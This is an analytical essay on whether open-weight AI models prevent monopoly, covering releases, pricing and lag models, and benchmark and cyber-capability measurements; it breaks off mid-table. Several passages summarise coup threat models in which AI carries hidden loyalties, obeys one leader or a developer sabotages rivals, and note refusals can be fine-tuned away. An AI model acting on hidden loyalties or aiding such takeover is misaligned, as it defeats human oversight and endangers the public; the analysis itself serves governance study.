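# Open-Weight AI Models as a Check on Frontier Monopoly

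## Open-weight models and the claim that they prevent monopoly

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download and run, because its maker has published the trained numbers, or weights, that produce its behaviour. A closed model stays on servers that its owner or the owner's partners control, and outsiders can only send it requests. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Since 2023, companies in the United States, China and Europe have released increasingly capable open-weight models, and by late 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by a few months on common tests. Many executives, researchers and officials conclude from this that no company or state can keep advanced AI to itself if rivals, users and governments can all download something nearly as good. We call this the counterweight claim.

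### Weights, training and inference

A large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and coding agents, is a mathematical function that takes in text cut into short pieces (tokens) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. In training, a program runs the function over an enormous amount of text, measures how far each prediction was from the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further on conversations and tasks, rewarding good results, and store the final weights in a set of files. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) gave the size of these files as 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so each takes up a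 little over half a byte.

Inference means running the finished model. A developer pays for training up front, but inference uses more computing power with every request. Customers of a closed model buy inference through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the provider's servers and receive the model's answer. Because the weights stay with the provider, it can set the price, log traffic, filter requests, turn customers away, and change or retire the model, within the limits of its contracts and the law.

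Someone who holds a model's weights depends much less on its maker. A hospital could run the model on its own machines, so that patient records never reach an outside company. It could alter the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of its own examples, though the same technique lets a malicious user remove the refusals that the maker trained in. It could also keep using the model after the maker changed its mind about releasing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can close an open one again. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, treats this permanence as a risk too. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model, and a repair reaches only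 users who choose to install it.

The largest models still need powerful hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running a model of 816 billion weights on two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The model runs at a usable speed because it uses only 42 billion of its weights, about one in twenty, for each token. A user without such machines can rent inference from a hosting company. For the user, this is much like buying API access to a closed model, except that several companies can host the same model. According to Willison, seven were already serving K3 on the day its weights came out, so a user turned away by one could try another.

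### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, objects to this. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) lists a model's three main components as the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and training on it. An open-weight release supplies only the weights. Open-source AI has to leave everyone free to use, study, modify and share the system. For that, OSI's definition requires the weights, the complete code for data processing and training, and what OSI calls "data information", according to InfoQ (2024).

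That last item is a compromise. Developers must describe their training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, as All Things Open explains, but they need not publish the data. Requiring publication could push them into breaking copyright law and would rule out open-source models built on private material such as medical data.

Hardly any prominent release meets even this softer standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe OSI asks for. Tse and colleagues likewise write that most of the frontier models people call open source come without the training pipeline or the datasets. The exceptions are mostly models well short of the frontier. Ai2, an American research institute, publishes everything for its Olmo models. This has let researchers insert new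 information into Olmo's training data and observe what the model memorised and forgot, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

The missing parts matter to the question of monopoly mainly because users are less independent without them. A user who has the weights but not the data and code can alter a model but not rebuild it. Once the model falls behind, the user has to wait for somebody to train another base model, a large model trained from scratch that others can adapt. Publishing the data and code as well would reduce that dependence somewhat, but anyone who repeated the training would still have to pay for the chips.

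### Releases from 2023 to 2026

- 24 February 2023: Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the files online, and Meta could not get them back.
- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, with results close to those of OpenAI's o1. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.
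- 5 August 2025: OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, eleven days after unveiling the model. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available.
- 10 August 2026: Meta returned to open weights, after a year in which it had backed away from them, with Muse Glimmer. This is a small model of 30 billion weights which, as Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported, runs on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics card.
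- 15 October 2026: Meta released the much larger Muse Spark Open.
- Early November 2026: Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. The company had been selling access since 23 October. On that day Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that an independent index placed only one closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, above it.
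- 1 December 2026: Amazon released Ergo, a model of 1.1 trillion weights and the first open-weight model that the company had developed itself.

### The counterweight claim as a chain of conditions

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, is the most prominent advocate of this claim. In 2024 he argued that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies, though a year later he seemed to be retreating from that position (Fortune, 2025). He returned to the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, this time in terms of a balance of power. He argued that if a few people, companies or governments (or an AI itself) hold superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human ability, everyone else will be worse off, so it is safer to distribute it widely. Meta has a commercial interest in this argument. According to *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes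 an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026), it has "struggled to keep up" with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that trails its competitors has less to lose by giving its models away. That interest is a reason to check the argument, but the argument may still be right.

For open-weight models to do what the claim says, five things have to be true together:

1. Some developer keeps releasing strong models with open weights.
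2. Those models stay close to the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at the time.
3. People other than the makers can run the models and adapt them.
4. A model that trails the leader still gives its user power.
5. Governments keep release lawful.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. The supply of new models, for example, depends on a handful of companies that choose to publish at this level and can reverse that decision. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. If every developer stopped publishing new models, the weights people had already downloaded would keep working but slowly become obsolete.

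Mozilla cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months on average. But such comparisons can include only models that outsiders can test. If a company uses its best model internally for half a year before selling access, the true lag is longer than the measured one. The measured gap also depends on the test. Ergo solved 65 percent of the software tasks that Amazon (2026) keeps out of its training data, more than any other open-weight model, while Opus 5.5 solved 85 percent. On one of the public coding tests in the same announcement, however, Ergo scored slightly higher than Opus 5.5.

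People may be unable to run or adapt a model even when they can download it for free. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Amazon tuned Ergo for chips it designed itself, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily customers could initially run the model themselves. Licences can also restrict use. Moonshot's terms for K3 require large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. In practice, open weights may shift control from the companies that train models to those that own data centres, though Amazon does both.

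Whether a trailing model confers any power is the least settled of the five, and the standard illustrations don't cover it. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine first that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins in court even when in the wrong, and then that everyone has such a lawyer and justice improves. Open weights that lag the frontier produce a case in between, where everyone has a very good lawyer and a few parties have a better one. Whether the better lawyer would always win or a very good one would be enough depends on the dispute.

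Finally, whether open-weight models remain legal depends on politics. According to Mozilla, officials in Washington debated banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could not reach every existing copy, but it could stop companies under U.S. jurisdiction from publishing new models, which would cut off the supply as well.

Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. Open-weight models are a better counterweight the closer they come to the frontier, but releasing them also becomes more dangerous if frontier capabilities include, for example, serious help with biological weapons. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set stricter capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a provider's filters and monitoring don't come with the downloaded model. Developers who followed that advice would withhold open-weight models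 at capability levels where closed models could still be sold. The gap between open and closed models would then be widest in the capabilities that are most worrying for one developer to hold alone.

### What a monopoly on AI could mean

People who argue over whether open-weight models prevent monopoly often mean different things by monopoly. Economists mean market power, a seller's ability to keep prices above what competition would allow. An open-weight model that trails the leader can still do much to limit that power, since buyers with routine work have little reason to pay extra for the leader. Willison noted that Moonshot AI's launch price for K3.1 Pro was half what Anthropic charged for Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol cost the same as K3.1 Pro, so closed competitors were also holding prices down. Most of the seven early hosts of K3 charged exactly what Moonshot did, so having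 multiple hosts did not immediately lower the model's price.

Control over who may use AI, and for what, is a separate matter, since a company could have it while charging nothing. Meta's essay conflates the two. Much of the access it promises is through a service whose terms Meta would still set, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its maker loses this control altogether. The lag matters less here, because a user who fears losing access may prefer a year-old model that nobody can switch off to a better one that might disappear next month. Tse and colleagues make a similar distinction, listing competition between firms and a wider say over how AI is developed and governed as separate benefits of open weights.

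The most serious kind of monopoly is exclusive possession of a capability that would let its holder overpower everyone else. Zuckerberg's example is a single person with superintelligent skill in computer security, who could break into almost any system. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a reply to the essay, compares this to a television fantasy in which one family rules the world through a near-monopoly on dragons. The family then splits, both sides keep their dragons, and the series is about the war that follows. The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. So even if open weights did end this kind of monopoly, the result might not be peaceful. Zuckerberg does not ask for full equality. He expects police, armies and other defenders to have more computing power than the people they guard against, and in some cases more advanced models. Whether open weights prevent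 this kind of monopoly depends on how far they lag behind the leader. A four-month lag would matter little to a buyer comparing prices, but it could be decisive if the leader can do something in that time that the others cannot resist or undo.

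## Theoretical arguments on whether the second-best model limits the leader's power

A free model that is nearly as good as the leader's can limit the leader's prices without limiting what the leader can do. The effect on prices is easier to work out because it depends only on how much each model is worth to a buyer.

### The price ceiling

Suppose a buyer has a task that is worth V dollars if the leader's model does it and v dollars if the best open-weight model does it. Running the open model costs c dollars per task. Several hosts compete to run it, so they charge about c. The buyer gains v − c by using the open model and V − p by using the leader's, where p is the leader's price. The buyer chooses the leader's model only if V − p is at least as large as v − c, which means that

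p ≤ c + (V − v)

The leader can therefore charge at most the open model's running cost plus the value of its own model's advantage, as long as the open model is worth running (v greater than c). If it isn't, the buyer's only alternative is to leave the task undone, and the leader can charge up to V, as if the open model did not exist.

The numbers in this table are invented. In the middle row, a software fault costs its owner $1,000. The leader's model fixes the fault in 80 percent of attempts, and the open model fixes it in 60 percent.

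| Task | V | v | c | Highest price with the open model | Highest price without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a contract | $10 | $9.50 | $0.50 | $1 | $10 |
| Fixing a difficult software fault | $800 | $600 | $5 | $205 | $800 |
| Finding a security flaw that only the leader's model can find | $10,000 | $0 | $20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The open model lowers the highest price for the easy task by 90% but does not affect the price for the task it cannot do.

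The running cost c never falls to zero because every inference request uses computing power. Ben Thompson gives the example, in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, of a provider that spends 50 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, or $50 million to earn $100 million. An open model that needs a lot of computing power per task has a high c, so the leader can charge more.

A closed rival's model caps the leader's price in the same way, but the rival can raise its own price or withdraw the model, whereas published weights remain usable.

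### Power from exclusive access

The ceiling applies only to what the leader sells. In the last row of the table, the leader might gain more by exploiting the security flaw than by selling the answer, and the open model would do nothing to prevent that. Political worries about AI monopoly are mostly about cases like this.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the worry to the takeover of a whole country. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. Such AI could make a coup easier if AI soldiers and officials obeyed a single leader, if someone built a hidden loyalty into widely used systems, or if only a few people had access to the strongest capabilities. Open weights bear most directly on the last of these. *AI-Enabled Coups*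 argues that if everyone had these capabilities, it would still be hard for a small group to take over, since different actors could keep each other in check.

They expect access to narrow instead. Frontier training runs keep getting more expensive, governments might merge the leading projects, and the first developer to automate AI research might pull away from the rest. That developer could then extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on rivals or sabotaging their training runs. They also give reasons, which they think are weaker overall, why the number of frontier developers might grow. Companies might catch up at low cost, as DeepSeek did with R1, weights might be stolen, and profits might attract new companies.

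They argue that making every capability public would do most to prevent exclusive access but would also give dangerous capabilities to terrorists and hostile states. They therefore propose sharing strategic skills widely, giving hacking skills first to the people who secure critical systems, and keeping military skills among several government bodies. Where the capability is most dangerous, Forethought wants a group of vetted institutions to check the leader using the leader's own model. The counterweight claim relies instead on the public checking the leader with a somewhat older model. The three also warn that a few people can keep exclusive power over a model that everyone shares if they control the computing power needed to get the best results from it.

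Open weights would do even less about AI that obeys one person. If a country's armed drones took orders only from its president, having a good model at home would not help its citizens much.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a mixed verdict on openness, which he defined as releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights as promptly as practicable. His definition does not mention weights. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them can then field AI close to the best, and a single developer is less likely to become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits. This is close to the counterweight claim, but Bostrom thought openness would also change who wins.

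If computing power is the bottleneck, influence over AI goes to whoever can afford it, in practice those who already have wealth and political power. If computing power is plentiful and only ideas are missing, openness could instead help a small group gain control of the future, because the group would need to add only the last idea to those already public. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate r per year, and building the AI takes k ideas. Someone who works alone for y years has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a particular idea, and p^k of finding all of them. For a group of n researchers, the probabilities are q = 1 − e^(−rny) and q^k. With invented values of ry = 0.1, n = 10 and k = 5, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher, but only 6.6 times as likely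 if four of the five ideas are already public.

Bostrom also thought a closer race would be more dangerous. If a safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system is finished, a developer with a rival just behind it may not dare to wait, as one with a comfortable lead could. He concluded that, if the priority is to avoid a global catastrophe, the political effects of openness seem negative on balance, even though openness makes a monopoly by a small group less likely. One reason is that many independent powers would find it harder to agree on restraining a technology that favours attackers.

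He also noticed that a developer could be open while AI is weak and closed once it is strong. This would avoid the dangers of late openness, but it would also mean that early openness does not commit anyone to sharing the benefits later. Meta's changes of course since 2024 show how easily a developer can reverse a policy of openness.

Publishing weights also equalises developers less than publishing algorithms, which is what Bostrom had in mind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander recalls that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because they assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. On that assumption, anyone with an open model would have been their own frontier lab. He writes that in practice people can use an open-weight model but not improve on it. That is slightly too strong, since users can fine-tune a model, but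 each release still gives them only one finished model while the leader works on the next.

### Thresholds and contests

How much a trailing model is worth depends on whether its user has an opponent. Many tasks without one, such as translating a letter, transcribing an interview or writing payroll software, require a certain level of ability, and ability beyond that adds little. A model that could translate the letter last year can still translate it today, whatever the leader has released since. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the investment firm a16z, quotes Bruce Schneier and Jim Waldo as saying that open-source developers were showing that "smaller is often good enough".

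In contests such as stock trading, election campaigns and war, only relative strength counts. If both sides' models become ten times better, neither side gains on the other. Checking an AI system for hidden loyalties is also a contest, between whoever hid the loyalty and whoever is looking for it. Forethought warns that auditors may miss such a loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the developer's.

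A repaired security flaw stays repaired however good the attacker's model becomes, so even an old model can permanently fix every flaw it can find. But an attacker with a better model looks for the flaws that are left. According to Astral Codex Ten, supporters of open weights argue that good people can use them to defend themselves. This makes sense against criminals who have the same open models, but it works against the leader only if the leader's model finds nothing important that the defender's model missed.

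The counterweight claim depends on both kinds of success. Open-weight models only have to pass thresholds to hold down prices or give a hospital a fallback if it loses its AI service, but they have to remain competitive in contests to stop someone from overpowering everyone else. Evidence that open models do most people's work well enough therefore has little bearing on whether they can prevent the most serious kind of monopoly.

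Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, treats AI development in the United States and China as a contest. It argues that distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can bring Chinese AI to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. The company still wants governments to crack down on distillation, though a lead of a few months would hardly be worth defending if all that mattered was passing capability thresholds.

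### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every d months, and open-weight models reach each level L months after the leader. The leader is then L/d doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(L/d) times that of the best open model. With a lag of four months:

- if capability doubles every four months, the leader is 2 times as capable;
- if it doubles every two months, 4 times;
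- if it doubles every month, 16 times.

A chart of the lag would show a flat line at four months in all three cases.

Progress could speed up this much if AI takes over AI research. Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson, one of its three authors, of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. A four-month lead would then equal about the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. If capability had previously doubled every four months (an invented figure), three years of progress would be nine doublings, making the leader 512 times as capable as a rival four months behind.

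The formula treats the lag as constant while progress accelerates. If the doubling time falls from four months to one and the lag also falls from four months to one, the ratio is still 2. Some causes of the lag, such as the time needed to build a data centre, are hard to shorten. Others, such as working out how the leader achieved something, should take less time once followers have AI researchers of their own. But these would be weaker than the leader's, so the followers' research would probably speed up later or by less.

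Followers have good reasons to keep competing. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Forethought, the cost of developing a frontier model was rising 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling threefold. At those rates, matching a two-year-old frontier model would take a ninth of the original computing power, while developing a new frontier model would cost about six times as much as the old one did. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, likewise argues that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier. Neither point gives a reason to expect the lag to disappear.

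Capability might also advance in jumps, for example by quadrupling all at once every eight months. That is still an average of one doubling every four months, but with a four-month lag, the leader would be four times as capable as its followers for four months and then level with them for the next four. The smooth formula would instead make the leader twice as capable throughout. The average might be good enough for a buyer comparing subscriptions, but someone planning a cyberattack would strike during the four months when the lead was largest.

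The bigger difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. "Twice as capable" could mean handling tasks twice as long, making half as many errors, or doing the same work with half the computing power, and these can improve at different rates. Ratios between scores are also meaningless when the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

A given ratio can also produce different advantages in different contests. Economists often model contests with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock, in which a side with strength x beats a side with strength y with probability x^a / (x^a + y^a). The exponent a sets how much strength matters. If a is 1, a side that is 16 times as strong wins 94 percent of the time. If a is 0.25, it wins 67 percent of the time, and a side that is only twice as strong wins 54 percent. In a lawsuit where the facts all favour one side, a would be close to zero. In a race to find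 and exploit the same security flaw, it could be very high. Acceleration favours the leader whenever a is above zero, but the size of the advantage depends on a as well as on the doubling time.

Each side's strength also depends on how many copies of its model it can run. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. A rival with equally good weights but a thousandth of the chips would be much weaker.

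### The leader can use open results too

Leading labs can also learn from open research. Moonshot has described several of the design changes in Kimi K3, including new ways of moving information through the model. According to the launch post that Interconnects quotes, these changes, together with better training and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into capability. One of the design changes resembles a design that researchers introduced in late 2024, and Lambert finds related designs in recent models from Alibaba and Ai2. OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same publications while keeping some of their own research from Moonshot.

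Suppose the leader knows everything its followers know, plus some things it keeps private. Publishing more adds to the shared knowledge, so the leader's private knowledge becomes a smaller part of the total, but the leader still has it. The leader can also download and run any open-weight model, so it need never have a weaker model than the public does. A follower may still overtake the leader through better research or more chips, but openness alone will not put it ahead of a leader that pays attention to what others publish.

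Some knowledge also leaks from closed developers to their rivals. Bostrom mentions staff and interns who carry ideas from one company to another, and rivals can use distillation, which means training their own models on a closed model's answers.

### Whether open weights deter investment

The arguments so far assume that the leader keeps investing regardless of open models. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts this. In a 17 July 2026 post about Kimi K3, reproduced in onusoz (2026), he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter companies from spending on data centres and other AI infrastructure.

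The price ceiling shows how this could happen. When a leader releases a new model, V − v is large, and it shrinks as open models catch up. Ball had written in June that labs have only a few months after a release before competition compresses their margins (quoted in Willison, 2026). Research and training can make up more than half of a major lab's spending on computing, according to Palladium. For each dollar such a lab spends on serving customers, it must also earn back more than a dollar of research and training costs, which a company hosting someone else's open weights avoids. According to cloudmagazin (2026), free models may spread existing AI through the economy faster and still slow the development of better AI.

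Ball then argued that if open-weight models dominated and investors did not pay for them, AI would probably become a public good that the state provides as "digital public infrastructure", an outcome he called "full AI communism". He recalled that while he was in government, people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where startups could train models at a subsidy and then give them away. If he is right, open-weight models would undermine their own role as a check on monopoly, because one public provider would replace several competing companies. Forethought warns that putting frontier development into a single project could significantly raise the risk of a coup.

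In Interconnects, Lambert accepts the first half of this argument: strong open models leave closed labs with less profit to reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money, which will delay the most transformative AI. He considers this good for society because it spreads power and allows more time to solve hard problems. He still expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies in the world, and he thinks the comparison with communism was mistaken. But he concedes that the freedom to customise an open model could stop mattering if closed models get too far ahead.

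Other replies dispute that openness slows progress. Onur Solmaz (onusoz) commented sarcastically on how well cartels accelerate progress compared with the open sharing of science. *Open-source communism*, a response to Ball, argues that he is applying economic intuitions to a field that historically has not behaved like an ordinary market. Bedor, in *Arguments against open source AI are very bad*, points out that commercial software is built on open-source software.

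Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the idea that the state must supply public goods. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Open-source software is the standard example of a public good that private parties supply. The operating system Linux replicated much of what Windows did and still became the basis for Android and much of the world's cloud computing. The article argues that American AI companies could likewise stay competitive if their models were cheaper, more efficient or better suited to particular uses.

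This is a good answer to the claim that open models must end in state provision, but a weaker one to the claim about investment. Programmers can build an operating system in small contributions over many years, whereas somebody has to pay for a frontier training run before there is anything to share. Bostrom had argued that a rule pushing everyone towards openness would have an ambiguous overall effect on progress. It could reduce research, because monopoly profits reward innovation. But copying takes time, which gives an innovator a short monopoly anyway, and a company may own something that becomes more valuable when the idea spreads, as a maker of AI chips does when more people run models.

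Private companies have reasons to release strong models without a subsidy. Ball himself suggested that Chinese developers do it partly out of ideology and partly because few people would pay for a Chinese model that is behind the frontier. They may also lack the chips to serve everyone. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. A company in that position gives up less by letting others host its model. In the United States, a week after Ball's post, Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) presented open-source software as a shared foundation that American engineers had built on. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 235 companies signed the letter. OpenAI, Ball's employer,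 added its name later.

It is hard to fully justify both Ball's fear and the fear of monopoly for the same task, because both depend on V − v. When the difference is small, open models may deprive the leader of revenue, but the leader has little exclusive capability to abuse. When it is large, the leader can charge for a capability that no one else has. Open weights therefore threaten a lab's income mainly on threshold tasks. In contests, customers will keep paying to get ahead of one another, and armies may pay the most. A leader could lose most of its profit on office work and still find backers for the capabilities that people least want one company to hold alone. If the state did end up paying for the frontier, it might be because it wanted that advantage for itself.

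## Benchmark measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones range from about two to ten months. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests, the dates used to measure the gap, and how clearly one model must beat another to count as better.

### How to compute a lag

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that gives each model a score. Turning scores into a lag takes three steps:

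1. Take an open-weight model's score and the date its weights came out.
2. Find the first closed model that scored at least as high.
3. Count the days between the two releases.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

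By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The 64-day figure is how long the public waited to download a model as good as Fable 5.1, while the 93-day figure is the age, on 3 December, of the best capability anyone could download. That age rises by one day every day and falls only when an open model sets a new record, which gives its chart a sawtooth shape. Averaging the lag over every day will usually give a longer figure than averaging it over release days, even for the same models.

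The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, so a customer willing to depend on Moonshot's servers waited only 52 days.

A lag can be measured only after the gap has closed, so these figures don't show how long the present gap will last. On 3 December the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Nobody can compute the lag for that level until an open-weight model reaches it.

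### Lags in general capability

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from July 2024, was level with the best closed model for a few weeks.

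In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the measurement for the first five months of the year and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11). This time, for each day, it identified the best open-weight model and the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better.

To decide what counts as significantly better, Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. Under its generous rule, an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the old closed leader in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

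The reason for the generosity is that the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, the leading open model that spring, scored 152, with an interval from 148 to 159. That interval contains the scores of both GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158), which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's comparison is more precise than the interval suggests, because it compares the two models within the same redraw, where some errors affect both. But I would not read much into a one-month difference between two such lags, including the rise from three months to four. Epoch averaged over score levels in one study and over days in the other, and the earlier estimate's interval includes four months.

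Mozilla used a different measure, the 50 percent time horizon from the research organisation METR. This is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and found that open models trail by about 4.4 months. At that lag, the closed leader's horizon is 1.74 times as long as the best open model's. If the closed leader can complete 12-hour tasks half the time, as Claude Opus 4.6 roughly could, the best open model of the same date can complete tasks of about seven hours half the time. Mozilla describes the calculation as a simplified reproduction, so the lag is better read as roughly four months.

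*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) tracks the lag by individual release. It compares 324 open models on one version of Artificial Analysis's main index and keeps the 23 that set a new record for open models when they came out. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The scores of models from 2023 are noisy because they could barely do any of the index's tests, which are hard for today's models.

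*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid that problem by using different tests for each period: school mathematics and short programs for the first chatbots, competition mathematics and expert questions for reasoning models, and long computer tasks for agents. In the agent period, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

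### Lags in cybersecurity and visual reasoning

Open models' lag in a particular skill can be longer or shorter than their lag on a general index. Governments have studied the lag in hacking most closely, because it is roughly the time defenders have to fix their systems before a new attack capability becomes available to everyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. AISI reported that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a web application, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, with each model given five attempts per task.

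In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-guarded company.

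In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump, so a lag of four months up to that point did not mean that open models would need only four months to make the same jump.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on ExploitBench, which gives them 41 real flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser and has them build the most powerful attack they can from each. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. In a later CAISI test, Kimi K3, whose weights came out three months after the April jump, scored 32 percent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and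 colleagues, 2026) reports that in September CAISI judged a newer model, GLM-5.3, to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

By October, GLM-5.3 had nearly reached the level of the April models in cybersecurity, but the newest closed models scored higher. On a version of the ECI that uses only cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the newest closed models scored 171. Barry puts the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

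This lag looks longer than AISI's estimate of four to seven months, but Epoch counted back from October, and Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August. Measured from the model's release, the lag was probably closer to four or five months. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores come from only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 also trailed the leading models in a private test by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The test did not measure the lag in time.

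Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models interpreted 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture being assembled. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. That lag is longer than most of those on general indexes, which depend heavily on text and code, but the test is a narrow basis for a conclusion about vision in general.

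### One open model with lags from two to seven months

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many people tested it. Its weights came out on 16 June 2026. The differences in this table come only from the tests and the scoring.

| Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
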